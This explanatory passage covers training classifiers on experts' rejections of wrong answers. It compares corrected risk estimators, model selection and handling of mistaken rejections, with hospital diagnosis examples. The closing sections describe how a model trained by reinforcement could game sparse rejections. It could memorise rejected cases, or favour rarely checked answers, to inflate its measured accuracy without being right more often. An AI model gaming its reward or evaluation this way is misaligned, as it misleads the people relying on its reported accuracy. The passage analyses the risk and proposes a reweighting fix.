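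The table compares this penalty with the unbiased one and with two earlier remedies from Ishida and colleagues. One remedy keeps parts of the estimated risk from falling below zero, and the other reverses the training step. The figures, all from Chou and colleagues, show percentage accuracy on test pictures from ten classes.

| Pictures and model | Unbiased penalty | Stop at zero | Reverse the step | −ln(1 − p) |
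|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple model | 85.0 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 90.0 |
| Handwritten digits, more flexible model | 80.1 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 94.7 |
| Photographs, deep network | 10.9 | 30.8 | 37.4 | 47.1 |

The network trained with the unbiased penalty was barely better than guessing on the photographs. The earlier remedies helped the flexible models but made the simple model slightly worse, probably because it had less capacity to overfit.

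In *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed another penalty that can't be negative. For each group of cases with the same kind of label, they calculate the average loss a perfect model would have and penalise the distance from that value. They report consistent improvements, but to use the method, a hospital would have to know or estimate the share of each class in each group.

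The unbiased formula isn't always the best way to choose between trained models. Ishida and colleagues held back a tenth of their training data and used it to pick the best of 1,500 versions of each model, from six learning rates and 250 training passes. They compared the unbiased formula with each method's own criterion for two older training methods on four data sets. Using the formula raised test accuracy in four of the eight comparisons, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 33.4 to 25.9 percent. Picking the best of 1,500 noisy scores has the same risk as picking the best of 25 workflows.

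### When a rejection is wrong

A wrong rejection harms training more than a correct one helps, because it trains the model to avoid the right answer, while a correct one removes only one wrong option. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026) say in *CAVA* that even a few of these mistakes can destabilise training. They also consider current training methods workable only up to about 20 classes.

Their remedy uses a small set of pictures with true labels to estimate which class each training picture most resembles. If that is the class an annotator ruled out, the method flags the rejection as a likely mistake. A developer can remove the flagged cases or use the rejected classes as true labels, since a wrongly rejected class is the right answer. The researchers report that this improved every training method they tried.

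Reusing the flagged cases is risky when wrong rejections are rare. In the earlier example with 10 percent false rejections, 20 of the hospital's 70 hits came from a specialist wrongly rejecting the right answer. If the hospital used the AI system's answer as the label in all 70 cases, it would correct those 20 mistakes but replace 50 correct rejections with wrong labels. Mai and colleagues' formula for the share of flagged cases that are real mistakes also gives 20 out of 70, or 29 percent. Removing the 70 cases would avoid the wrong labels but discard most of the evidence about the system's errors.

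### Learning to choose what specialists seldom reject

A developer could also use rejections in reinforcement learning, where the model tries an answer and receives a reward or a penalty. The simplest rule is to penalise the model only when a specialist rules out its answer. If there are four options, routing is random and specialists make no mistakes, a right answer is never penalised and each wrong one is penalised a third of the time, so the model gets its highest average reward by answering correctly.

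This remains true when the judge makes mistakes, as long as they are random and not too common. If there are four options and 3 percent of rejections rule out the right answer, the right answer is penalised 3 percent of the time and each wrong answer about 32 percent. With K options, the right answer keeps its advantage as long as fewer than 1/K of rejections are mistaken.

Repeated training on the same cases is more dangerous. If the cardiologist has ruled out heart disease, the model can avoid every penalty on that case by always answering "cancer", whether or not the patient has cancer. A model that memorised all 750 rejections would produce no hits and appear 100 percent accurate on those cases. If it chose among the other three options at random, it would be right only a third of the time, and the hospital would need fresh cases to notice.

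When experts reject some wrong answers more often than others, training on their rejections can bias a model, even with an unlimited supply of new cases. In the earlier example, the neurologist had time for only 100 of her 250 cases, so a wrong answer of "neurology" has a 10 percent chance of being penalized, compared with 25 percent for a wrong answer of "cardiology".

Suppose a patient has a 55 percent chance of heart disease and certainly has no neurological disease. If the model answers "cardiology", it is wrong 45 percent of the time and has an 11 percent chance of a penalty. If it answers "neurology", it is always wrong but has only a 10 percent chance of a penalty. Training on these rejections would therefore push the model towards answering "neurology" when it is unsure, even though that answer can't be right.

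A system with this habit would score higher on a test with the same uneven labels. If it changed 100 wrong answers from "cardiology" to "neurology", the expected number of hits would fall from 25 to 10. Its estimated accuracy would rise by about 7 points, although it would be wrong just as often.

If the neurologist's missing cases are a random sample, the hospital can correct for them by counting each of her hits as two and a half, which restores the advantage of the more likely diagnosis.
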